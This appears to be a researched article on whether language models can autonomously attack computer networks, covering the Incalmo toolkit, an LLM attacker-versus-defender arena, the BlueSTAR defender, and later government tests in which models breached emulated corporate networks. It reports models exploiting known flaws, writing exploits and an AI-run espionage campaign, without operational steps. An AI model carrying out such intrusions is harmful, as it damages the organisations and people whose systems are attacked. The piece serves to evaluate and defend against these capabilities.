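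In their slides, Singer and colleagues set out three requirements for an arena and an idea for meeting each one:

1. Researchers should be able to test complete attackers and defenders with many different strategies, instead of a single component such as a firewall. The team's answer is a set of general commands for writing them.
2. The same attacker or defender should work on different networks. The arena uses modular software that doesn't depend on any one network's details.
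3. New networks should be quick to create. A specification framework lets the operator describe a network instead of building it by hand. Singer told the mnemonic security podcast that the Equifax copy and nine other networks had taken about three weeks.

Perry already had versions of all three, so the arena seems to extend that work to attackers and defenders run by language models.

Singer described the ranking in general terms on the podcast. A researcher might write 14 defenders, run each against a hundred attackers and see which did best. The same contests would also rank the attackers. The ranking is only relative, since a mediocre defender can come first if the attackers are weak. It also depends on what counts as a win. A defender that disconnected every host would stop any attack but also halt the company's business, and the abstract includes no scoring rule that would penalise this.

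The early finding is that LLM defenders can thwart LLM attackers. The abstract gives no success rates and names no models, so the finding shows only that the defenders succeeded at least sometimes. Singer had described a similar experiment on the podcast, from a paper then in submission. Incalmo attacked a network while an LLM agent acting as a security analyst looked for suspicious activity and used tools to stop it. He said the defenders worked "pretty well". The arena talk may draw on the same experiment.

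*BlueSTAR*, by another team (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), provides much fuller evidence on LLM defenders. The team tested one on two live networks that combined office computers with industrial equipment. They first had an LLM read the raw security logs, but the best model was 3.7 times too slow to keep up, only 3.8% of its detections were correct, and running it for a year would have cost $37 million.

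BlueSTAR therefore uses ordinary software to condense the logs into a short list of warning signs. Fixed rules respond at once to familiar attacks, and the LLM handles what the rules miss, using a record of earlier warnings and responses. In one attack, where the signs were too ambiguous for the rules, the full system protected all five assets and the rules alone protected none. In another, an intruder kept returning with a stolen login. The rules alone only ended each session, while the full system went on to block the login.

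This resembles the Incalmo result, in which models also did better once other software handled the raw output. Boboila and colleagues also count the disruption a defender causes as part of its score, which would penalize a defender that disconnects everything. But their attackers did not change methods in response to the defender, as a capable LLM might. The study makes the arena's finding more plausible but does not confirm it.

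### What Singer has said in public

Singer made most of his public comments in the second half of 2025. The university announced Incalmo in July, the trade press covered it over the following weeks, and he recorded the podcast sometime before November.

He has repeatedly said that the result surprised him. Security Boulevard's *And Now, LLMs Don’t Need Human Intervention*, from August 2025, quotes him from a report on the study as saying "we were surprised by how well it worked". On the podcast, he said the speed had also shocked him. The system needed about an hour for attacks that would have taken a person much longer to plan. He estimated that many security teams need 15 minutes just to look at an alert, so defences would have to react at machine speed.

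Singer thought there was still some time to build automated defenders, and told the podcast's host that he didn't expect such attacks "tomorrow". There was very little time, as Anthropic reported in November 2025 an espionage campaign against about 30 targets in which an AI system did 80–90% of the work, according to Boboila and colleagues. People were involved at only four to six decision points, but this still made the campaign less autonomous than the attacks in Singer's experiments.

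Singer supports the technology mainly because it would make testing cheap enough to do often. In the July release, he looked forward to AI systems that test networks continuously and bring this protection to small organisations. On the podcast, he added that defenders could train their own systems on thousands or even millions of automated attacks, including some that no criminal has tried yet.

Singer acknowledged that an automated attacker could bring down computers if a company ran it on a live network. The company could attack a copy of its network instead, but he called making such copies "very hard". An attack in the Incalmo study cost at most $15 in model fees, and for a small firm, building and updating an accurate copy could easily cost more than the attacks.

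The release also contains his best-known line, "We're entering an era of AI versus AI in cybersecurity". On the podcast, he predicted that within three to five years, security work would consist of developing autonomous attackers and defenders, with little role for people in running them. He saw an opportunity to tailor defences to each part of a network, so that an HR employee's computer is treated differently from a database. He said earlier attempts had failed because people had to do so much of the work. In the same interview, he doubted that customers would let an LLM operate unsupervised in their networks, which fits poorly with his prediction, though he may have expected that reluctance to fade.

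### "Real-world" attacks in the headlines

The exaggeration in the coverage began with Carnegie Mellon University's release, titled *LLMs Can Autonomously Plan and Execute Real-World Cyberattacks*. The attacks took place on emulated, undefended networks, and only the breaches that inspired some of them were real. Its text described the Equifax attack as taking place in "a controlled research environment". Singer was also more careful than the title, saying in the release, "This isn't something that's going to take down the internet tomorrow".

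TechRadar's *AI LLMs are now so clever* had an even more alarming headline, in which the writer feared that things would only get worse. Near the end, the article quoted Singer's caveat that the team had nothing that could "just autonomously attack the internet".

Several headlines also emphasised that the attacks needed no human intervention. This was true once an attack had started, but people had written the tools beforehand. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Security Boulevard that the researchers had given the model better tools and clearer instructions rather than making it smarter. She compared this to giving a child a well-designed science kit instead of a pile of wires.

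The most accurate headline was on Campus Technology's *LLMs Need a Translation Layer to Launch Complex Cyber Attacks*, published on 8 August 2025. (The article also attributes to Singer a remark about a milestone. It gives no source, and the remark is in neither the university's release nor the podcast interview, so it is weak evidence of what he said.)

### Whether models still need a toolkit

Even the accurate headline was partly out of date within two months. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a document on the new model's abilities and safety, included tests on nine of the Incalmo networks. This time the models worked without Incalmo, from a command line with standard, widely available security tools.

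Sonnet 4.5 did as well as or better than earlier Claude models on almost every measure. It obtained critical assets on a network of 30 hosts, including 15 web servers, where every earlier model had failed. But no model obtained anything on five of the nine networks. Anthropic considered this a critical gap in Sonnet 4.5's ability to attack networks by itself. It expected such gaps to close quickly and said that better models were making specialised toolkits "less necessary".

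A follow-up in January 2026 gave more detail on the Equifax copy. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Sonnet 3.5 without Incalmo stopped before finding any targets. Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack with standard tools in two of five attempts. It identified the old software flaw without looking it up and wrote a working exploit for it. Schneier (2026) quoted the announcement in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* and predicted that automatic exploitation would bring a major change in cybersecurity.

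Two in five is an impressive result for a model without a custom toolkit, but the Equifax flaw is one of the best documented of the past decade, and a model that can recall it may do much worse on an unfamiliar network. Older models with Incalmo had obtained at least one critical asset on nine of the ten original networks, so the toolkit was still very useful at the end of 2025.

By December 2026, the need for it was much less clear. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, builds simulated company networks to test how well new models can attack them. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on cybersecurity. On 1 December, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra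 solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these networks.

The institute calls this network Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the design also went through a security review. The test therefore measured whether a model could find a way in that the designers had not intended.

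GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

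Some of the conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the public versions should be much harder to use in this way. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. This makes the result harder to interpret but probably doesn't explain it, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have had the same advantage and never got through. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

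Singer's finding that models mostly fail at multi-host attacks without a system like Incalmo was accurate for the models he tested, but these results show that it no longer holds for the best ones. His team also found that small models with Incalmo beat large ones without it, which suggested that the toolkit mattered more than the model. On Zero Energy, however, switching models was enough to go from failing every run to completing them all.

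The team's argument that models were unlikely to add new exploits to Incalmo also looks weak now, because Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own exploit for the Equifax flaw less than a year after the first version of the paper.

Singer's broader claim, that an LLM can plan and carry out an attack across a whole network, now has much stronger support. The main doubt about Incalmo was that its tools closely matched the flaws in the test networks. Zero Energy had no planned attack route, so nobody could have designed tools to match one.

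A toolkit may also still help weaker models, including those an attacker could download and run privately. Testing this would require running the same recent models on the same networks with and without Incalmo. The Zero Energy runs can't show whether a toolkit helps, and their times and costs aren't comparable with Incalmo's because the networks are so different.

Neither Sonnet 4.5 nor the Astra models faced an active defence, so the new results also don't test the arena's finding about defenders. A defender that could stop the LLM attackers of early 2026 might fail against GPT-6.2 Astra, although defenders can use the stronger models too.
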